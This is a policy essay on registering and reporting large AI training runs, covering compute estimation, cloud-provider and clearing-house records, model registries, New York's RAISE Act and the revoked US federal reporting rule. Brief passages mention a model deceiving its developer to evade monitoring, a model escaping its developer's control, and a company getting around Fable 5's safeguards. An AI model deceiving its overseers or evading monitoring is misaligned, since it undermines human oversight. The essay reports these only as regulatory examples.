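# Registering and reporting large AI training runs: registries, cloud providers and clearing houses

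## What would be recorded, and who would record it

Companies train the largest artificial intelligence models in a small number of very large computing jobs, each of which can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Since 2023, governments have been deciding whether an authority should know about these jobs, and whether the developer, the company that rents out the chips, or both should report them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told developers to report the largest jobs to the US government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar reporting duty, which is in force.

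A second set of ideas comes from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required dealers in swaps (privately negotiated contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates or defaults) to pass standard contracts through clearing houses and report their trades to data repositories. AI developers now sign large private contracts for computing capacity, and exchanges have announced futures on the price of renting chips. This raises the question of whether clearing houses and data repositories would also suit computing power.

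### The size of a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model. It starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and ends with a finished set of values for them. During the run, chips pass enormous quantities of text or other data through the network in batches, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the network's predictions more accurate. The developer can then copy the weights and use them to answer users, which engineers call inference.

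Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the car's speed. Laws use training compute to set a compute threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value.

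A developer can estimate the total before switching anything on. Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice that, or 4 FLOP. Together they give the usual formula:

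training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer planning to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens would estimate the training compute as 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and 4% below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110.

The formula is not reliably accurate to within 4%. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, while a fuller count that included the extra computation for long texts gave 4.06 × 10^25. A proportionally equal correction would put the imaginary run over 10^26, as would training on another 1.7 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token (mixture-of-experts models),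 the formula must count only the active parameters, or its estimate will be far too high. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) accept any method that is accurate to within 30%.

The other way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 94 days, or 67 million chip-hours, to finish the imaginary run.

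Engineers and lawmakers also disagree about which compute should count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The EU counts compute cumulatively. If a developer privately generates 100 synthetic examples with an AI model and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the total to include the compute for all 100. It excludes failed experiments that informed only the staff. The imaginary run is so close to 10^26 that the choice of definition could decide whether its developer has to report it.

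### A contract for capacity

The developer has to secure chips months before the run. Meta, Google and Amazon are large enough to own theirs, but most AI development takes place on rented chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A developer renting chips for a large run will usually make a compute commitment, a contract to buy or supply a stated amount of computing capacity over a future period.

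Suppose the imaginary developer commits to 30,000 H100s for a year, or 263 million chip-hours. The run will use about a quarter of that. The developer could use the rest to train two more models of the same size, serve its customers, or resell the time to another company, and the contract would not show which it intended. The most likely use is running finished models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes most AI computing to this, because users send these models millions of requests a day. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* (2026) describes AI laboratories buying capacity for both training and running models, at prices that the two sides negotiate privately and do not report.

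A developer can also assemble a single run from several contracts, or from none if it owns its chips. An authority that collected every compute commitment in the world would therefore know which companies could train a very large model, but not which of them had done so.

### One run under four arrangements

The imaginary run begins on 1 June and ends in early September. The developer rents the chips from a single cloud company under a contract signed in January.

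**The developer reports.** The developer knows more about the run than anyone else, and knows it earlier. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer typically knows the approximate parameter count and the most compute it can get three to twelve months before the run. It knows the architecture and the amount of data one to three months before, and small test runs refine the compute estimate in the last weeks. It has a settled configuration and committed chips only in the final two weeks, and it learns the exact total when the run ends. An official could therefore get a rough warning months ahead, a good estimate shortly before the run starts and a precise figure after it finishes. The law can also require developers to report things that no outsider could observe, such as the results of safety tests. However, the official is relying on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of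 AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or detect an unreported run.

**The compute provider reports.** The cloud company knows from January who its customer is, how many chips the customer has reserved and for which months. From 1 June it also records how much the customer uses, since cloud companies already track usage to the chip-hour for billing, as the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) points out. It may also be able to tell training from inference without reading the customer's data. Sastry and colleagues note that machines serving users need constant internet traffic, while machines in training mostly read data stored locally.

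By September, the provider can report that a named customer kept 30,000 chips busy for 94 days on something that looked like training. It cannot see the number of parameters or training tokens unless the customer discloses them. With only the 67 million chip-hours and the usual 30–50% range for utilisation, it would estimate the total at between 7.2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it could not tell whether the run crossed 10^26. The provider's records are more useful for ruling runs out, because a customer that used two million chip-hours all year cannot have trained this model there. If the developer had split the work between two cloud companies, each would have seen only its own part.

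**A registry is an official record of developers, models or training runs.** The developer normally files the entry. Because entries follow a standard form, officials can compare a model with its predecessor or with another company's model. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose national databases covering a model's architecture, its size, and the compute and data used to train it, with entries due before public deployment. If the imaginary developer releases its model in December, officials might first read about it in November, two months after training finished. That is late for some purposes, because a capable model can do harm while it is still in use only inside the company that made it, as Sastry and colleagues warn. A government could instead demand entries before training, but the figures would be rougher. It would also have to decide who may read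 the entries, since competitors and journalists could also read a public registry.

A **central counterparty** is a clearing house that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. The developer and the cloud company would each deal with it, so neither would bear the risk of the other's failure. On the day of signing, it would record the parties, quantity, price and dates. Every day after that, it would track the contract's value and the collateral behind it. Because its role is tied to the January contract and has no connection with the run, it would receive no new information on 1 June, when training starts, or in September.

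The contracts that exchanges have planned so far would reveal even less about training runs. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, and the data firm Silicon Data set 5 October 2026 as the first trading day for two compute futures. A rival plan from Nodal Exchange, described in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), provides for clearing and cash settlement. Under cash settlement, one side pays the other the difference between an agreed price and an index of rental prices, and no chips change hands. So a trader who has never trained a model could hold a large position, while the developer of the imaginary run might hold none.

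### Recording is not netting

The first three arrangements keep records so that an authority can see development that might be dangerous early enough to ask questions or step in. A central counterparty exists to reduce losses when a contracting party fails, largely by netting what each party owes against what it is owed. If the developer owes $100 million to one firm, another firm owes the developer $80 million, and the clearing house stands behind both contracts, the developer owes the clearing house $20 million. If the developer then collapses, $20 million is at risk instead of $100 million. Even as protection against default, central clearing has limits. *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (2013) points out that when two firms clear only some of their contracts, they give up part of the offsetting they could have done between themselves.

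Clearing generates records, which is probably why the two aims get confused. But a clearing house is concerned with net amounts, and an inspector looking for training runs would want the figures before netting. A broker that buys a year's use of 30,000 chips and resells all of it has a net position of zero, but the chips are still running somewhere, and the inspector needs the name of the last buyer. Finance has a separate institution for this purpose, the trade repository, which records contracts for regulators without becoming a party to them.

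A system can also achieve one aim while failing completely at the other. A clearing house could ensure that every compute contract in the market is paid in full while one of the buyers trains a model that no official has heard of. Even if a registry held an accurate entry for every run, it could do nothing to help a cloud company whose largest customer had gone bankrupt.

### Why keep a record at all

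The basic argument for reporting is that governments cannot apply safety rules to training runs they do not know about. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government usually learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it publicly. Compute is convenient to report because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider has some chance of checking it later, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

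Advocates add that the burden is small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year. That was a fair description when almost no one could train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass that level, in February 2025. It expected, by extrapolating from the trend, around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A small office can read 30 short filings, but if each one is supposed to lead to a serious examination of the model, the burden on developers and the state will depend heavily on whether legislators raise the threshold as runs grow.

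Keeping the records secret is the harder problem. A file showing what every leading developer is training, on how many chips and by what method, would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to reporting, call it "a uniquely attractive target" for espionage and add that officials who later take jobs in industry could take the information with them. Collecting less information would reduce the risk. The total number of operations reveals little, but officials would need the architecture and training recipe to check it, and those reveal a lot.

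Some opponents of a registry object less to the record itself than to the licensing that might follow. A registry only records training runs, whereas a licensing official could refuse them. Critics expect licensing to shut out new competitors and give existing companies influence over the rules. A registry could easily lead to licensing, because a licensing office would need much the same information. The World Economic Forum's article, for example, starts from the fact that cloud companies already meter compute and goes on to outline a permit system in which a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs.

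## The proposal for a national model registry, and New York's register of developers

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a law that would require companies to describe their largest models to the government. Hadfield, a law professor, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

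Under the proposal, anyone developing a generative model slightly beyond GPT-4 would have to describe it to a secure office inside a federal department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The description would cover the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would not have to hand over the weights or data files, and officials would keep the description confidential. The government would not test or approve the model.

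The scheme relies on a ban on unregistered models. Nobody, whether developer or customer, could lawfully deploy one or use its services, so a bank that wanted to build on a new model would first ask for proof of registration. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares this to the rule that penalises employers who hire people without checking that they may work in the country. The government would need few inspectors, because commercial customers would do most of the checking, and a foreign developer would have to register before it could sell anything. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might check the registration each time it calls the model. Officials could then quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

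But customers can only check the registration of a model that someone offers to sell. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted governments to learn who is training the most advanced models, and a company could train one and use it in its own research for a year without any customer checking whether it was registered. Hadfield's later paper leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only internally should also have to check the registration.

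Hadfield would set the compute threshold at the limit of the government's knowledge, which in 2023 was just past GPT-4, and would move it as the technology advanced. Legislators generally choose a threshold as a rough guess at where danger begins. Registration under Hadfield's proposal would let officials see the whole field, but would not indicate whether a model is dangerous. Running the registry would also train the staff of any future regulator.

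### What a model's entry would contain

*AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote in 2024, set out the idea in more detail. Besides the architecture, size, compute and data, a developer would report where the data came from, what hardware it used, how it protects the weights from theft, which safety tests it ran and their results, and how it monitors the model after release. It would also report whether it had published the weights, because a company cannot withdraw a model once other people have copied it.

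A model would need an entry if it met any one of four conditions, which the authors offer as an example:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if someone has demonstrated that it makes work in such a field easier

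The imaginary run from the previous section, with 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would miss the first three. It could easily meet the fourth, whose threshold is a thousand times lower than the first. But whether a general-purpose model meets the fourth depends on what someone has shown it can do, and the best evidence comes from testing the model after training.

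To limit the paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it had, say, 20% more parameters or training compute than the family's most capable model. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would also check their entries twice a year.

Much of the argument for the registry rests on comparison with other industries. The EU makes companies register, with safety data, any chemical they manufacture or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the government who has access to them. These examples show that registration is an ordinary legal requirement, but they come with more oversight than an AI registry would. Inspectors visit the pathogen laboratories, and officials run background checks on key staff. Hadfield's 2026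 paper adds that independent researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot afford to reproduce a frontier model. An official reading an AI registry would therefore depend unusually heavily on the developer's honesty.

The comparisons also count against the deadline proposed in *AI Model Registries*. The paper says that drug companies register with the Food and Drug Administration before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacturing, and nuclear facilities come under review from the design stage. Under its proposal, an AI developer would register just before public release. The paper concedes that governments should eventually see models during development, since a developer could lose control of one during testing or thieves could steal its weights. It proposes a later date partly because companies train many models that they never release.

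The paper proposes that national governments run the registries themselves, with little outsourcing, and fine companies a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply. Customers would still have to check that a model is registered, as in the 2023 proposal.

### Registering a developer, a model or a run

A registry could list developers, finished models or training runs. A register of developers shows officials who is in the business, who owns each company and whom to call in an emergency. A register of models shows what each company has made. Only a register of runs would show that a company is training something now, how many chips it is using and when the run will end. Executive Order 14110 came closest to a register of runs, since it covered training that was under way or planned.

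Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, whichever models it trains. They point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, although it probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models do better with more time to work on each question, and a count of training compute doesn't include that time.

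They also doubt that officials can define training compute clearly enough to administer a threshold. Large runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy of the weights, and it is unclear whether the lost work should count. If a model kept learning after release, its training would have no end date. If American states answered these questions differently, a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

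These are strong objections to using compute to decide which companies the law covers, but weaker objections to recording runs. A legislature could use spending to identify the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, and still require each of them to give notice before a large run. The definition of a run would then matter less, because the law would already cover a company whose model fell just under the compute threshold.

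### New York's register

Hadfield's 2026 paper calls it striking that the United States has no registration regime for AI. New York will have one for developers from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, then negotiated a rewrite with legislators and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

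The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

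Revenue is a poor guide to who can train a powerful model. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most capable model in the country without registering. It would still have to publish a short report when it released the model, and to report serious incidents, but the Act's penalty clause names only large developers. A test based on spending, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, would cover this laboratory in its first year.

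The register belongs to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the code that creates the register, sets out what large frontier developers must file. A disclosure statement gives the company's names, its main address and its New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held company also lists every owner of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more and so will often have none to list. The company renews the statement every two years,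 or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. DIGIT publishes the list of companies that have filed and divides its running costs among them.

Nothing on that list concerns a particular model. A company must publish a transparency report with each new model, but the report covers matters such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments. Neither document has to include the training compute, the number of parameters or the data. A company has to work out whether it has passed 10^26 operations to know whether the law applies to it, but the Act never requires it to report the figure to the state.

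A large developer must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. These summaries are due every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another timetable. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, reports that the Department of Financial Services wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

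The other filing is the incident report, which a developer must submit within 72 hours of establishing that a critical safety incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae, citing the department's page, reports that this faster notice does not replace the report to the state.

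The definition of an incident is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft as an incident only if it led to death or bodily injury. However, if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, that could count before anyone was hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

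The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law. DIGIT must let only authorised staff see the assessments, though it may pass both to other government bodies. From January 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised figures on incidents. This is roughly the confidentiality that Hadfield and her co-authors wanted, applied to much less technical information.

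The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making misleading statements about risk and breaking the company's own published safety framework. DIGIT can separately charge a company $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to register. That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. A fine of 1% of revenue, on the model that *AI Model Registries* recommends, would be at least $5 million. The attorney general might argue that the larger penalties also cover an unfiled disclosure statement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies.

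California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, and it protects whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether companies comply. An auditor could check a company's statements against its internal records, which neither California nor New York requires.

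### A run in progress

Suppose the imaginary run begins on 1 June 2027 at a company already on New York's register. The run will end at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, but the company plans to follow it with reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that this later work takes 10–20% of the total computation. It would bring the total to between 1.07 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the model would become a frontier model in the autumn, after the main run had finished. Suppose also that the company's staff start using the model in September and the company releases it to the public in December.

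| Date | What the company does | What New York receives | What a model registry on the 2024 plan would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Reserves chips | The company's names, owners and contacts | Nothing |
| 1 June | Starts the run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mid-July | Is halfway through | Nothing, unless there is a critical safety incident | Nothing |
| September | Finishes the run and begins internal use | Nothing yet | Nothing |
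| By 30 October | Continues training and testing | A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Nothing |
| December | Releases the model | A public transparency report, without the training compute | A full technical entry, shortly before release |

From June through August, DIGIT would know that the company existed and how to contact it, but not that the run had started, where the chips were, how many there were or when the run would finish. The company would not have to update its disclosure statement, because starting a run changes none of the names and addresses on it. Its quarterly summary in July would cover only the models its staff were already using.

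Even the incident rule may not apply during a training run. A developer must report incidents that involve its frontier models, and the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In mid-July the unfinished model has used less than half of that, so the company's lawyers could argue that it is not yet a frontier model. The company is plainly a frontier developer, though, because that definition includes anyone who has started the training and intends to pass the threshold.

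New York might take longer to learn about a new developer, because the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company with all its staff and chips in Texas could train its first large model there and wait to file its first disclosure statement until it was ready to sell to New Yorkers.

The state's new testing centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, but it will not fill these gaps. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

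DIGIT could probably fill some of them itself. The Act lets it decide the form of the disclosure statement and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use that power to require a notice before each large run, giving the expected compute and the start and end dates. But it may not have the staff to use such notices, since it made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026.

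### Licensing by another name

*AI Model Registries* responds to critics who expect a registry to lead to licensing. Its proposed registry would set no standards for models, so any developer that filled in the form truthfully would be entitled to register. The paper also argues that licensing would be premature, because nobody yet knows which safety tests a model should pass, and denies that the registry is a "foot in the door".

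The answer is much less convincing about how a model might be removed from the register than about how it gets on. The 2023 article presents de-registration as a penalty for incomplete or deceptive disclosures. By 2026 Hadfield was describing suspension as an off-switch that officials could use when they detected a serious enough risk. They might even act on a dangerous capability that one developer had disclosed and others had not yet looked for in their own models. Because customers could not use an unregistered model, suspension would end its sales immediately. Officials with that power could do most of what a licensing authority does, but developers would have no published standards to follow to stay in business.

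Hadfield's own history of registration gives the critics some support. Medieval guilds and chartered companies kept registers of members, which helped them control who could enter a trade and who profited from it. Modern professional registers let the state end a lawyer's or doctor's right to practise. *AI Model Registries* also lists measures that a registry would later make possible, including licensing, restrictions on access to the most powerful models and mandatory off-switches. The paper calls for evidence of a need before any of these is adopted, but a future legislature could adopt them without it.

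In practice, New York's law is much further from a licensing scheme than the 2023 proposal, although it is worded like one. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the Act gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement and no power to suspend one. Customers have no duty to check the list, and a company that ignored the register would owe a daily charge but could keep selling its model.

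Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the governor had already raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", although the portal had not yet opened. It is hard to attribute this to the register, because a governor worried enough about AI to create one might well want a kill switch anyway.

Governments can also stop a model without a register. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing before release, criticizes the order because it was not based on a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. A confidential registry with test results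 from every leading developer would have given officials other models' results to compare with Fable 5's.

The power to suspend is also the easiest part of the proposal to remove. A legislature that wanted only the information could drop suspension and the duty on customers, and rely on fines large enough to matter to a company with $500 million in revenue. If it wanted to keep suspension for emergencies, it could list the permitted grounds in the statute and let developers appeal quickly to a court.

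## The US federal reporting rule and what replaced it

The US government has tried once to learn about large training runs before they finished. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or could easily be modified to.

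A company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model.

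The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Such a survey goes out of date within months and reaches only companies that officials already know about, so in September 2024 BIS proposed permanent reporting in a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

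### What companies would have filed

Two activities would have triggered a report:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second

The network speed matters because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. A cluster of slowly connected machines might have the same theoretical peak computing speed but would be much less useful for a single training run.

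A company would email BIS a list of any such activities it planned for the next six months on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have another 14 days to fill in anything missing, and seven to clear up anything BIS still found unclear. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm each quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

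The duty would have covered anyone located in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. A foreign developer that rented an American cluster from abroad would not have had to report its training run. The order separately directed cloud providers to identify such customers.

### A run between two reports

A cluster just large enough to be reportable could carry out a reportable run surprisingly quickly:

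10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That assumes every chip works at its theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster could therefore finish three such runs in the roughly 91 days between quarterly reports.

The six-month plans were the most important part of the proposal because they could have warned BIS of a run before it started. If companies had to report only what they had already done, BIS would not have learned until 15 July of a run that started on 16 April and ended on 15 May. By then the weights would have existed for two months, and the company could have been using the model throughout. With the plans, the same run would have appeared in the 15 January notice if the company had planned it by then, and otherwise in the 15 April notice, the day before it started. Erben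 and colleagues found that developers usually know a run's approximate size three to twelve months ahead, so BIS would probably have had at least one warning of most runs.

The proposed rule could still have missed some training runs. It did not require companies to update a notice between the quarterly dates, so a company could have decided on a run in late April, finished it in June and not reported it until July. Larger clusters make this easier because they finish runs sooner. A cluster with a peak of 10^21 operations per second would pass 10^26 operations in under three days at 40% utilisation, although a run of 10^27 would take 29 days. To punish a company for leaving out a plan, officials would also have had to prove what its managers intended on the reporting date.

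The cluster trigger was high for its time. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their usual training speed, or about half that many if officials counted the chip's 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. The imaginary developer's 30,000 H100s would have been well below the trigger, and its main run would have fallen just short of the training threshold.

Reinforcement learning would later have taken the model's total training compute past 10^26 operations. The proposal's definition of training included reinforcement learning, but the threshold applied to a "training run", and the proposal did not specify whether to add separate stages together. The developer could have argued that it had conducted two runs, both too small to report. New York's law avoids this problem by adding later training to the original total.

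The two triggers would have given officials a partial cross-check on runs above the threshold. If a cloud company had reported a new cluster that could do 10^26 operations in a month, and no developer had reported a run on it, BIS could have asked why. The reason might have been innocent, such as the cluster serving users all day. The cloud company would not have had to report what its customers did, but BIS would have known which facility to ask about.

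### The arguments over the proposal

FedScoop quoted Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that the rule would help the government keep pace with new developments in AI. BIS had a good case that the reporting burden would be small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

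BIS invited public comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), BIS was particularly interested in how often companies should report, how it should collect and store their answers, and whether to change the thresholds.

Storing the answers securely was probably the hardest part. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive", and the answers would have recorded in one place where the largest clusters were, how each company guarded its weights, and which dangerous abilities its testers had found. The law that BIS relied on prohibits officials from publishing such answers unless the President finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protects companies from disclosure by the government, but not from theft.

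BIS promised to update the thresholds as technology advanced, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators can do this well. A reporting threshold that has become too low mainly creates extra paperwork, but one that has become too high is worse because officials would not hear about some dangerous models.

### A defence law for a safety purpose

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 because Congress had passed no law on AI training that he could use. The Act lets the President make sure that American industry can supply what the national defence needs. It allows the President to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. These powers expressly cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

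BIS therefore had to present a programme about dangerous AI as a study of defence suppliers. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and surveillance equipment would soon depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them. It said the government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could sabotage them, and had to prepare for adversaries or terrorists using such models to develop weapons.

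Opponents objected that the Act exists to mobilise production, and that Biden was using it to supervise software research that the government had not ordered and might never buy. The wording of the Act gives some support to both sides. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and its power to collect information is broad, so a single survey was probably lawful. Quarterly reporting with no end date looks much less like a study. BIS answered that AI changes so quickly that the government needed an ongoing assessment. No court decided whether the Act authorised the reporting.

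The choice of law also limited what BIS could do with the answers. If a company had reported a planned run that alarmed officials, they could have asked the company more questions, but the proposed rule gave them no power to delay or stop the run.

### The end of the rule

The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110, which it called a hindrance to innovation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. BIS never issued a final version of the rule, so no company ever filed a quarterly notice. Grok-3, the first model above the threshold, appeared a month after the revocation.

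The reporting duty was easy to remove because it was only an instruction from one president to one department. A later president could restore it without a vote in Congress if the Defense Production Act were still in force. But a duty that changes with each president would be of limited use, because officials learn to interpret the reports by comparing several years of them, and a company that expects the duty to lapse has little reason to build a system for complying with it.

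### Testing finished models

When the Trump administration returned to the subject, it focused on what a model could do. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a voluntary programme and a classified benchmark that tests for advanced cyberattack skills. Officials would use the benchmark to identify "covered frontier models", and developers could then choose to let the government examine those models before release.

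Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that the government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to other trusted partners. Developers may also ask officials whether a model still under development would qualify. Law firms differ slightly on how significant the order is. Wilson Sonsini considers it consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary arrangements, whereas Ropes & Gray (2026) point to the "significant institutional architecture" behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that it could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

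A capability test avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a company found a way to train an excellent hacking model with 10^24 operations, the 2024 rule would not have covered it, while the benchmark would identify it once someone ran the test. But the test requires a model. A developer can test saved copies of the weights partway through a run and could show the NSA the results, though the order leaves that decision to the developer. If the developer waits until the model is finished, or never takes part, officials will learn nothing from the programme about when the run began, how many chips it used or where they were.

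The government's most forceful action that month also concerned finished models. The export-control directive that took Fable 5 offline came on 12 June, ten days after the order, and also covered Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that it had about 90 minutes' warning. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. The article also cites Reuters on Senate negotiations over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with an appeal to the federal courts. This power would be much stronger than a voluntary review, but if it covered only releases, a company could still train a model and use it internally without telling anyone.

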